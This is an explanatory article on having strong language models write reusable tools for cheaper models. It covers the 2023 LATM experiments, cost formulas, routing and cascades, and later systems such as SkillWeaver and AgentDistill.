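# Strong Models as Tool Makers, Weaker Models as Tool Users

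## What does it mean for one model to write tools and another to use them?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The most capable models cost many times more to run than the cheapest. One way to save money is to have an expensive model write a small piece of software once, then have a cheap model apply it to every later request of the same kind. The software is the tool, the model that writes it is the tool maker, and the model that applies it is the tool user. Cai, Wang and colleagues called this arrangement LATM (LLMs As Tool Makers) and tried it on six kinds of problem in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023).

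One of the six tasks was scheduling a meeting. Suppose A is free at 12:00–12:30, 13:00–13:30, 14:30–15:30 and 17:30–18:00, while B is free at 9:00–11:00, 12:00–12:30, 13:00–13:30, 15:30–16:30 and 17:30–18:00, and they need an hour together. No slot works, because their free periods overlap three times, for only half an hour each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, got 18.9% of such questions right when it answered directly after seeing a few solved examples. GPT-4, OpenAI's strong model at the time, then wrote a short Python function that goes through every pair of free periods, one from each calendar, takes the later start and the earlier finish, and returns the first overlap that is long enough. The function did the comparing, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to copy the two calendars and the meeting length into its inputs, and it got every test question right.

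### Calls, prices and tools

Software uses a language model by sending it a prompt, a written description of the task, and receiving text in return. Each exchange is known as a call. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. OpenAI's formula for customers is input tokens times the input rate plus output tokens times the output rate, with a separate rate for cached input.

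A strong model can cost far more per token than a weak one. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the product page of a small model, lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page of a far more capable model, lists $8 and $40. A call with 1,000 tokens in and 200 out costs $0.0002 on the small model and $0.016 on the large one, a ratio of 80. The ratio was a little over 15 for the two models that Cai and colleagues paired in 2023. The cost ratio on a given task can differ, since one model may write much more text than another before it reaches an answer.

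A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the meeting function itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual solution. The developer supplies a list of tools with the prompt. To use one, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and input values. Ordinary code outside the model runs the function and sends the result back in a new call, and the model continues from there. A model that acts and reads the results in a loop like this until it finishes a task is an agent.

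The model receives only a schema for each tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a schema consists of a name, a description in plain words and a formal list of inputs with their types. Its example is a weather tool that requires a location and optionally accepts a temperature unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. A schema for the meeting function would list two sets of free periods and a number of minutes as inputs. Developers can add a few sample inputs, each of which adds roughly 20 to 200 tokens.

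In the 2023 experiments, Cai and colleagues put the function's full code into the tool user's prompt, along with worked examples of turning a question into a call, and named the package a wrapped tool. Under Anthropic's current interface, the model receives only the schema of a developer-supplied tool and the results of its calls, not the code. It therefore cannot notice a mistake by reading the function, and it depends heavily on the description, which Anthropic calls "by far the most important factor in tool performance". So a tool maker has to write both code that works and an explanation that a weaker model can follow.

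### Who does what

Besides making and using tools, the system has to decide whether a suitable tool already exists for each new request. Cai and colleagues gave this job to a third model, the dispatcher, which compares the request with the descriptions of the stored tools. If one fits, the dispatcher passes the request and the tool to the tool user. If none fits, a strong model or a person handles the request directly, and the system saves the request until it has enough similar ones to make a tool from. The dispatcher can be a cheap model because matching requests to tools is easy enough.

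Cai and colleagues call the store of tools a functional cache. An ordinary cache stores past answers, so it helps only when someone asks nearly the same question again. The stored meeting function also works on calendars nobody has sent before.

The checker finds out whether a tool works before anyone relies on it. In LATM, the tool maker fills this role by writing tests for its own function. Other systems use a second model, and a person can also do it.

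One model can fill several of these roles. Cai and colleagues also ran GPT-4 as both maker and user, which gives up the saving on each call but keeps the benefit of doing the calculation in code. A tool can also run without a model as its user. The meeting function needs a model only because the request comes as a sentence in an email. If a calendar program supplied both sets of free periods in a fixed format, the function could run on its own, at almost no cost per use.

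### Other ways to save on a strong model

Tool making is an alternative to several better-known methods. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) define two of them in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. In routing, a separate component looks at each query and sends it to one of several models. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and the system uses a larger one only if the first answer looks poor.

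Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, work out how much routing can save. Let ρ be the cost of a strong-model query divided by the cost of a weak-model query, and let φ be the share of queries that go to the strong model. Compared with sending everything to the strong model, the bill shrinks by a factor of

ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

With ρ = 25 and φ = 5%, the factor is about 11. It can never exceed ρ, and it falls quickly as φ grows. Identifying the hard queries is difficult. In one of their examples, the weak model is right 90% of the time, the strong model is right 99% of the time, the target is 98%, and the router cannot tell hard queries from easy ones. It must then send about 89% of the traffic to the strong model, which reduces the saving to a factor of 1.12. The saving also depends on how many tokens the queries use. If φ is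 2% but those queries use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor drops from a predicted 17 to about 1.5. The prices in these examples are hypothetical, but the algebra does not depend on them.

A cascade avoids part of the prediction problem by looking at an actual answer. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) learned which combinations of commercial models to use for which queries, and matched the best single model at 98% lower cost in the best case. The saving is small wherever the weak model often fails, because every escalation requires a complete run of the strong model (*Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, 2026). *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compared cascades of different depths on five benchmarks and found that going beyond two models added little accuracy on average.

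A router or a cascade is also limited to choosing between answers that the two models would have given anyway. On the meeting problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone solved 18.9% of the questions and GPT-4 alone solved 55.6%, so even a perfect selector, choosing the right answer whenever either model had it, could not have solved more than 74.5%. With the function, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 100%. These are 2023 models on a problem that suits code unusually well, so nobody should expect such a large gain in general. Routing still works for requests that no function can capture, such as drafting a letter of condolence, where tool making offers little help.

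Distillation is the third alternative. The strong model produces examples, and developers retrain the weak model on them, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. *LLM With Tools* (Shen, 2024) describes researchers using advanced models to produce training examples of tool use, which costs less than collecting them from people, and warns that errors or bias in the generated data can carry over into the retrained model. After distillation, as after tool making, the weak model works alone. But what it has learned is stored in that one model's weights, which people cannot easily read, whereas a function is text that people can inspect and correct and that other models can use.

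| Method | What passes between the models | When the strong model costs money | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool making | A function and a description of how to call it | When it makes or repairs a tool | No |
| Routing | Nothing; each query goes to one model | On every query the router sends to it | No |
| Cascade | The query, after a poor first answer | On every escalated query | No |
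| Distillation | Training examples | While it produces the examples | Yes, in the weak model |

The cost of using the strong model grows with the number of hard requests in routing and cascades, but with the number of different kinds of request in tool making. Tool making is therefore worthwhile only if the same kinds of request recur. The methods also combine, since a dispatcher is a sort of router that chooses among tools. In a looser form of delegation, which Anthropic recommends for Haiku 5.5, a larger model plans a job and hands pieces of it to the small one. This also saves money, but the larger model has to plan again for the next job.

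### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor that Cai and colleagues cite is programming by example, which Daniel Halbert worked on at Berkeley in 1984. A person supplies a few worked cases, and the system writes a program that reproduces them. GPT-4 did much the same when it wrote the meeting function from three solved problems. By 2022 researchers were also having language models write a short program for each maths question, so that the computer did the arithmetic. This raised accuracy, but *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) observes that it produced no tools that anyone could reuse or test.

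Reuse at scale came from database research in April 2023. *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Evaporate, a system that turns large collections of documents into tables, for example by extracting the device classification from thousands of regulatory reports on medical devices. Evaporate could have a model read every document, which Arora, Yang and colleagues estimated would cost over $110,000 for Wikipedia's 55 million articles with GPT-3.5. Or the model could read about ten documents and write Python functions that extracted the same facts from the rest without using a model. The second method became cheaper at around 40 documents. With 10,000 documents per collection, it cut the text the model had to process by a factor of 110.

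At first, the model wrote single functions, which were cheap but scored 13.8 points lower than direct reading on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. Arora and colleagues then had the model write many functions for each fact. They scored each function against the model's own reading of a handful of documents, threw out the bad ones and combined the outputs of the rest in a weighted vote. This version beat direct reading by 10.1 points across 16 collections. The improvement depended on discarding a lot of bad code. Over 40% of the functions scored below 25 out of 100, so functions written by language models at that time needed testing before use.

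Two systems in which models write tools for themselves appeared in May 2023, the same month as LATM. In one of them, CREATOR, OpenAI's ChatGPT first writes a general tool for a problem, then decides how to call it, and revises both if the code fails. On competition maths it scored 59.7%, against 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program for each problem and could fix its errors. It scored 57.2% when it wrote the tool and the call in a single step, so separating the two steps accounts for less than half of the gain. One model did all the work and made a new tool for each problem, so there was no strong-model cost to spread over later uses of a tool.

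*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, kept its tools. GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one for crafting a stone shovel. A second copy of GPT-4 checked the programs, and only those that passed went into a library for later tasks. GPT-3.5 did minor jobs, such as writing the descriptions used to look programs up, and Wang and colleagues give budget as the reason for some of these. They also gave the finished library to a different agent, AutoGPT. In a new game world, AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar tasks without the library and succeeded in four of twelve with it. The sample is small. AutoGPT also relied on GPT-4, so the test showed tools being transferred between agents of similar strength. Cai and colleagues had an expensive model make tools for a cheap one, partly to save money.

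## How did the 2023 tool-maker experiments work, and what did they show?

Cai and colleagues tested LATM on six tasks. They took five from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test questions for language models, and wrote the sixth, meeting scheduling, themselves. Each task had 246 questions with known answers. They used three to write the tool, three to test it, and 240 to measure how well the tool user did. GPT-4 made the tools, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main tool user.

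| Task | What the question asks | What GPT-4's function does |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of five objects from clues | Tries every order |
| Shuffled objects | Five people swap places in pairs; say where one of them ends up | Replays the swaps |
| Bracket completion | Add the closing brackets that a sequence lacks | Keeps a list of the brackets still open |
| Word sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | Calls Python's built-in sort |
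| Remainders | Find a number from its remainders after three divisions | Tries each number in turn |
| Meeting scheduling | Find the earliest slot that suits two people | Compares pairs of free periods |

All six tasks have exact answers that a few lines of code can compute, so the selection favours tool making. The results therefore show how much a function helps when a good one exists, but not how common such tasks are among everyday requests.

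### How GPT-4 made a tool

Tool making had three steps, which Cai and colleagues call proposing, verification and wrapping.

In the proposing step, the researchers showed GPT-4 three solved questions and asked it to write "a generic Python function to solve this type of problems", using only Python's standard library. If the function crashed, they added the error message to the conversation and GPT-4 tried again, up to three times. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, to 0.3 so that a new attempt could differ from the last.

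For verification, GPT-4 received three more solved questions and wrote a test for each. Each test turned the wording of the question into inputs for the function, called the function, put the result into the required form of answer (such as the letter of a multiple-choice option) and compared it with the known answer. If a test failed, GPT-4 saw the error and could rewrite the test but not the function. This step could therefore fix a badly written function call or reject a bad function.

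Error messages led to a corrected mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. Cai and colleagues therefore describe verification mainly as a way to produce sample calls. But it was also the only check on whether the function gave correct answers, and three questions are a small sample of those the function will be used on.

The wrapping step combined the function and the three working conversions into one piece of text, called the wrapped tool. If GPT-4 ran out of retries in either earlier step, the attempt counted as a failure and produced no tool.

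GPT-4 had no further part in the task. For each new question, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the wrapped tool and the question, and wrote a few lines of code that converted the question, called the function and converted the result. It had one attempt per question, and its temperature was 0, which minimizes variation.

### The five-books puzzle

One of the logical deduction puzzles in Cai and colleagues' paper has five books on a shelf, colored white, green, brown, gray and orange. The gray book is to the right of the orange one. The green book is second from the right. The brown book is to the right of the white one and to the left of the orange one. Which book is third from the left?

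GPT-4's function takes a list of objects and a list of conditions. Five objects can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The function checks each order against the conditions and returns the first that meets them all. It contains nothing about books or colours, so it works equally well for runners in a race.

To use it, a model has to turn the four sentences into four conditions:

- position of gray > position of orange
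- position of green = 3
- position of brown > position of white
- position of brown < position of orange

Python counts positions from 0, so the second book from the right in a row of five is at position 3. Fixing the green book there leaves 24 of the 120 possible orders. The other three conditions force the remaining books into the sequence white, brown, orange, gray, so the full order must be white, brown, orange, green, gray. One more line of code picks out the third book, orange, and finds the matching option.

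This puzzle is one of the examples inside the wrapped tool, so GPT-4 wrote these conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write the conditions for puzzles it had not seen. It could translate the clues one sentence at a time and no longer had to combine them, which is the hard part of such puzzles. But if it wrote "greater than" where a clue called for "less than", the function could return a wrong order without any error message.

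The function for shuffled objects is similarly general. GPT-4 named it "square_dance" and called its main input the initial partners, but the sample question in the wrapped tool is about footballers trading positions. The function records who has what and exchanges two entries at each swap, so it works the same way for dance partners and positions on a pitch.

### Accuracy with and without the tool

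Cai and colleagues compared using the tool with prompting alone. On the four tasks from logical deduction to word sorting, the models without the tool used chain of thought, which means they saw examples with step-by-step reasoning and wrote out their own reasoning before answering. On the remainder and meeting tasks, they saw solved examples without reasoning and answered directly.

| Percent correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
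|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bracket completion | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Word sorting | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Meeting scheduling | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

With tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score over the six tasks rose from 38% to 95%, matching GPT-4 with the same tools and beating the 66% that GPT-4 reached alone. But its two largest gains, on remainders and meetings, were measured against a weaker baseline in which the models had no room to reason. On the other four tasks, where the baseline used chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 52% to 92%, compared with 86% for GPT-4 alone. On this fairer comparison, its lead over the more expensive model falls from about 29 points to about 6.

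A remainder question shows how hard the weaker comparison was on the models. A basket holds at most 1,188,877 durians. If they are divided equally among 41 penguins, 17 are left over. Among 107 dinosaurs, 42 are left over, and among 271 elephants, 260. The model has to work out how many durians there are, and the answer is 74,514. GPT-4's function finds it almost instantly by testing every number from zero until one fits. A model that has to state the number immediately has practically no chance, and both models scored zero. The tool user only has to copy seven numbers into the function's inputs, and both models got every question right that way.

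Logical deduction gained least, and it is the only task on which GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool stayed clearly behind GPT-4 alone. The function is unlikely to be the reason, because it tries every order and will find the solution if the puzzle has only one and the conditions are right. The remaining errors must come from turning sentences into conditions or from turning the resulting order into an option. GPT-4 also did no better with the tool, scoring 86.6% compared with 88.8% alone. With 240 questions, chance can move a score near 80% by about 5 points in either direction, so this drop is no evidence that the tool did harm. The result suggests that a function adds little for a model that can already do the reasoning, at least when most of the difficulty is in reading the question.

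On brackets, the cheaper model scored higher as a tool user than GPT-4, 92.2% to 87.5%. Part of that gap may also be chance, but Cai and colleagues examined the failures and found a cause. The function reads a sequence from left to right, adds each opening bracket to a list, removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, and returns closing brackets for whatever remains. The tool user should pass on the sequence unchanged, but GPT-4, which could solve part of the problem itself, sometimes closed a few of the brackets first. Suppose the sequence still needs "])" and the model adds the "]" before calling the function. The function then returns only ")", and the answer is wrong even though the function works and GPT-4 closed the bracket correctly.

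### Would GPT-4's reasoning have done as well as its code?

GPT-3.5 Turbo might have benefited from any worked material by a stronger model, even without a program. To check this on two tasks, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 solve example questions using the prompt "Let's think step by step", then gave its written reasoning to GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of the human-written examples.

| Percent correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo | With reasoning by GPT-4 | With reasoning by people | With the tool |
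|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8 | 66.4 | 79.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 63.2 | 61.6 | 99.6 |

Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo examples of GPT-4's reasoning instead of examples written by people made almost no difference on shuffled objects and lowered its score by nearly 30 points on logical deduction. So the benefit of tools on these tasks came from having a computer carry out the procedure. With GPT-4's examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still had to carry out every step itself and could make a mistake at any of them.

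The comparison covers only two tasks, both almost purely procedural, and it used only solutions to particular questions. Cai and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to write general instructions for a weaker model, which might have worked better.

### Weaker tool makers and weaker tool users

Cai and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo as the tool maker. Each model made five attempts per task, and an attempt succeeded if the function passed verification.

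| Successful attempts out of five | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0 | 3 |
| Shuffled objects | 0 | 4 |
| Bracket completion | 5 | 5 |
| Word sorting | 5 | 5 |
| Remainders | 5 | 5 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0 | 3 |

Five attempts are too few to say much about any single task. But across the three tasks on which the models differ, GPT-4 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed mostly because its functions worked only on the three examples it had seen. Cai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's ability to accept longer prompts may also have helped, since the whole conversation, including error messages, stayed in the prompt.

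The other three tasks, half of the total, didn't need a strong model, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could have made its own tools for them. It wrote a working bracket function every time, even though it solved only 20.4% of bracket questions without a tool. Writing down a familiar procedure was much easier for it than following that procedure without making a mistake.

For the tool user, Cai and colleagues went down the range of older OpenAI models, giving all of them the same tools by GPT-4.

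| Percent correct with the tool | Logical deduction | Shuffled objects | Bracket completion | Word sorting | Remainders | Meeting scheduling | Price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | $0.002 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 35.8 | 60.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | $0.02 |
| davinci | 11.6 | 62.1 | 16.4 | 26.6 | 99.6 | 62.9 | $0.02 |
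| curie | 6.5 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 93.1 | 59.1 | $0.002 |
| babbage | 11.6 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 75.0 | 23.2 | $0.0005 |
| ada | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.0 | $0.0004 |

The average falls from 95% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 76% for text-davinci-002, 47% for davinci and 14% for ada. A correct function is not enough, because the tool user must also be able to call it. How hard that is depends on the inputs. Even ada could copy the seven numbers of a remainder question two times in three. Word sorting requires little more than copying a list of words, yet davinci managed only 26.6%. On logical deduction, the four weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five options, probably because much of their code failed to run or returned nothing usable. Cai and colleagues do not report how these older models did without a tool, so we cannot tell whether the tools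 helped them.

A model's price was a poor predictor of whether it could use a tool. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a tenth as much as davinci and the same as curie, but it was far better at using tools than either.

Cai and colleagues noticed that older models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, often used tools worse than versions without it. They suspect that this training weakened the models' ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The difference is at most a tendency, since text-davinci-002, a tuned model, beat the untuned davinci on every task. The table shows mostly untuned versions because the tuned ones often did worse.

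### Finding the right tool for each request

In the experiments described so far, each question was already paired with its tool. To test whether a system could handle a mixed stream of requests, Cai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the dispatcher, the model that matches requests to tools in the functional cache. Its prompt listed each stored function's name, purpose, inputs and output. The dispatcher replied with the name of the matching task, or with "unknown" if no function fitted.

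In one test, all six tools were in the cache and the dispatcher had to pick the right one for each of 100 mixed questions. Over five random sets of questions, it was right 95% of the time, give or take 2 points. In the other test, the cache held tools for only four of the six tasks, and the 100 questions came from two of those four and from the two tasks without tools. The dispatcher had to decide whether a tool existed for each question or a new one was needed, and it was right 96% of the time, give or take 3 points.

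The dispatcher earned these high scores on an easy job, since a list of words to sort looks nothing like a string of brackets or a pair of calendars. The job would be harder at a company with forty functions that each extract something slightly different from an invoice. The 96% score also doesn't distinguish between two mistakes with different consequences. Overlooking an existing tool only raises the cost, because a strong model answers the question instead, while picking the wrong tool may give the user a wrong answer.

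Cai and colleagues tested the dispatcher's decisions and the tools separately, and report no accuracy or cost for the complete system on a mixed stream of requests. One of two untested parts of such a system is grouping requests by task. To make a tool, the system must recognise that six unfamiliar requests are of the same kind, but a reply of "unknown" does not show which requests belong together. In the experiments, the researchers had sorted the questions into tasks beforehand.

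GPT-4 needs six solved questions to make and test a function, and in the experiments the datasets supplied the answers. In a live system, a strong model or a person would have to solve the early requests. GPT-4 alone was right 55.6% of the time on the meeting-scheduling task, so the chance that six of its answers would all be right is about 3%, if the errors are independent. On the remainder task, that chance is zero. Letting the strong model reason step by step would improve these odds, but a tool often helps most on tasks where the strong model's own answers are least reliable. Having a person answer instead adds a cost that Cai and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

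The questions were also worded more regularly than real requests would be. Every meeting question follows the same template. A and B want to meet for half an hour, an hour or an hour and a half, and their free periods between 8:00 and 18:00 are listed in a fixed format. An email that offers "any time Thursday except over lunch" is much harder to convert into inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could find few good datasets of everyday requests in their original wording.

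### The same tasks with newer models

Researchers can no longer repeat these experiments with the original models through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of January 2024 for text-davinci-002, davinci, curie, babbage and ada, and 23 October 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Later models also need far less help with these tasks. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on four of the same tasks, without tools or solved examples. The models were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers.

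| Percent correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo with tool (2023) | GPT-4o, no tool | QwQ-32B, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 79.7 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| Shuffled objects | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Bracket completion | 92.2 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Word sorting | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

Both models roughly match or beat what GPT-3.5 Turbo achieved with a tool. Running code also adds little on these tasks now. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a Python program for every question, its average over the four tasks rose only from 94.9% to 96.9%. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that researchers have largely stopped using this set of tasks because the best models score above 90% and a question such as the five-books puzzle takes only a few simple steps of deduction. A tool can still save money on such tasks, because a short call takes less text than a long chain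 of reasoning, but it no longer improves accuracy much.

The gain from code can return when the questions get harder. Kazemi and colleagues replaced each old task with a more difficult one, and their version of shuffled objects has a much longer chain of swaps. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 29.5% of these shuffled-objects questions correctly in plain text and 59.0% when it wrote a program for each. On the new bracket task, it did worse with programs (6.5%) than in text (17.5%). In that task, the model must find the first mistake in someone else's worked solution, which takes reading as well as following a procedure. Each program was written for a single question, so these results do not test reuse. They do fit the 2023 pattern, in which code helped most when a model understood a procedure but could not carry it out reliably.

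In a more direct follow-up, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the LATM method, with a reworded prompt, to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that made its own tools and then used them. On one set of thirteen kinds of puzzle, it scored 77.6%, against 58.0% with chain of thought. On another ten kinds, the gain was much smaller, at 58.3% against 55.7%, but results within that set varied widely. Tools raised the score on algorithmic puzzles, such as grouping words that are anagrams of each other, from 48.6% to 90.2%, and lowered it on algebra from 56.8% to 38.6%. Tools reduced the amount of text more reliably than they improved accuracy. Over the whole benchmark, the model wrote about 174 tokens per question with tools and 3,206 with chain of thought.

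## What can a strong model hand over besides a single function?

In the 2023 experiments, every task came with one function, and the tool user only had to fill in its inputs. A strong model can also hand over a program that runs by itself, a collection of functions or a page of advice. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make software work with a new release of a package it depends on, where the release lacks a function that the software calls. The agent swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere, and a narrow test passes, but the full test suite shows that something else has broken. The agent then undoes the change, adds a small wrapper that supports the new release while keeping the old behaviour, and runs all the tests again.

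The agent could pass on what it learned from this job by writing a script that runs the full set of tests after every change and undoes any change that breaks them. Or it could write a checklist: reproduce the failure, prefer a local fix to a sweeping one, run every test before finishing. The script does the same thing whichever model starts it. The checklist works only if the model understands it, but it also covers situations that nobody could have programmed in advance.

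The forms below run from the one that leaves least to the tool user to the one that leaves most.

| What the strong model hands over | What the user must still do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A finished program | Start it, or nothing at all | The data or the surroundings change, and no model is there to notice |
| A function with a schema | See that it applies, fill in the inputs, use the result | Wrong inputs, or a misread result |
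| A library of functions | All of the above, and pick the right function or combine several | The user picks the wrong function, or none |
| A skill written in prose | Notice that it is relevant, read it, carry out the steps, judge when to depart from them | The user never opens it, misreads it, or follows it where it does not fit |

### Finished programs and single functions

Evaporate's functions for pulling facts out of documents were finished programs that ran without a model. A strong model can also turn a multi-step procedure into a program that calls a weaker model only for the steps that need one, so the weaker model no longer has to plan.

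Working out the program from the strong model's own runs is harder than it looks. Luo and colleagues point out that when an agent always calls two tools in the same order, the second may need the first one's output, or the order may be a coincidence. A program that copies the most common sequence can also leave out a condition, such as skipping the editing step when an inspection finds nothing to edit. A program built only from successful runs may have no valid next step when something is missing.

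A function with a schema leaves more decisions to the model that calls it, so its maker has to choose which inputs to expose. A meeting function that always looked for a half-hour slot wouldn't help people who need a full hour. If it only compared one pair of free periods at a time, the tool user would have to go through the pairs itself, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly.

Whether to write code or prose depends mostly on how mechanical the work is, and many jobs involve both mechanical steps and judgement. *Phronix* (2026), a system that learns from an agent's complete runs, puts fixed behaviour into executable tools and judgement that depends on context into written skills.

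### A library of functions for each website

A library lets the strong model prepare for many kinds of request at once. *CRAFT* (2023) had GPT-4 write a collection of code snippets, then retrieved suitable ones for each problem. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) built such libraries for websites. Its "skills" are Python functions that operate a web browser.

An ordinary web agent clicks, types and scrolls one action at a time and has to work out a site's layout as it goes. SkillWeaver has GPT-4o explore the site beforehand in three stages.

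In the first stage, the model proposes a short task to practise, one that people are likely to need again and that the library does not cover. It works from a screenshot, the site's name and address, a structured outline of the page and the functions already in the library. On Drugs.com, a medicines site, one such task was to identify a pill from its appearance. The model starts with simple tasks, and later functions can call earlier ones. For example, a function for filtering search results first calls one that closes a pop-up.

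In the second stage, the agent attempts the task on the site, and a language model uses the actions, screenshots and resulting changes to judge whether it succeeded. If it did, the model rewrites the sequence of actions as a general function. The function for pills, `identify_pill`, takes the imprint (the characters stamped on the pill) and, optionally, the pill's colour and shape. It opens the site's pill identifier, accepts the terms, fills in the form and presses the search button. A tool user can do all of this with one call. Once the function is written, a program checks the code for common mistakes, and the model rewrites it if there are any.

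The third stage tests the function on the site itself. If the function needs inputs, the model makes up suitable ones. The description of `identify_pill` includes a log of earlier runs, one of them with the imprint "93 5510", the colour white and the shape oval. The log also records an error that occurred when the function tried to click "Search", because several elements on the page matched. The model rewrote that line to select the right button.

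LATM needs six solved questions for each tool, while SkillWeaver needs none because a model checks whether each attempt succeeded. SkillWeaver can therefore work on a site that has no prepared test cases. However, a faulty function can enter the library if the model mistakes a failed attempt for a success.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o explore each site for 160 rounds. In each round, it either attempted a new task or tested an existing function. They then measured the results on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. They also gave the functions GPT-4o wrote to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

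| Percent of tasks completed | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with functions | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 17.8 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Map | 27.5 | 33.9 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| Shopping | 19.8 | 27.2 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| Content management | 18.7 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Reddit (forum) | 37.7 | 50.0 | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| Average | 22.6 | 29.8 | 9.2 | 14.1 |

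GPT-4o-mini improved on all five sites. Zheng and colleagues put its average relative gain at 54.3%, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o based on the scores in the table. Its rise from 9.2% to 14.1% over 812 tasks is unlikely to be chance. But its relative gain was larger because it started from a very low score. GPT-4o gained more in percentage points, 7.2 against 4.9, and even without the functions it completed far more tasks than GPT-4o-mini did with them. On the meeting problem in 2023, by contrast, a function had taken the cheaper model past the more expensive one. Web tasks leave more work to the model using the functions, since the functions cover only parts of each task.

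Even GPT-4o also made mistakes in choosing and calling the functions. Asked to save a hamburger recipe on the cooking site Cookpad, it did not recognize that it could use a function for searching recipes by type of cuisine. The function's name probably contributed to the mistake, because few people would call a hamburger a cuisine. In another case, the model chose the right function for finding chocolate chip cookies without nuts, but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" instead of "chocolate chip without nuts" and got no results. Zheng and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure with functions written by people, and found that GPT-4o-mini was worse than GPT-4o at making the calls. To make the choice easier, their system first filters the library for relevant functions and removes any that cannot run in the current state of the site.

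On 57 tasks across four live websites, functions also raised GPT-4o's average success rate from 40.2% to 56.2%. The rate rose from 65% to 87% on the medicines site but stayed at 11.1% on a car site. In four of the nine car-site tasks, the functions brought the agent to the page it needed, but it then failed at the last steps, which required understanding what was on the screen.

Functions that click through pages can also break when a site changes. `identify_pill` looks for a link named "Agree and Continue", so it will stop working if Drugs.com renames the link. Official programming interfaces avoid this problem, and good ones also work better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's functions did about as well as the official interfaces on the Reddit and shopping sites, but worse on GitLab and the map, where the official interfaces cover more.

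### One box of tools for several small models

*AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025) gets its tools from the strong model's ordinary work instead of a separate round of exploration. The strong agent, called the teacher, uses Claude Sonnet 4 to plan and GPT-4o to write tools. It works through a set of questions, writing whatever code it needs. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data, so any agent that supports the protocol can call them.

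The teacher worked through 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues kept tools only from runs that ended in the right answer, and only if the code ran. This filter is easy to apply but imperfect, since an agent can reach the right answer in spite of a bad tool. The collection also contained many near-duplicates and code written for one particular question.

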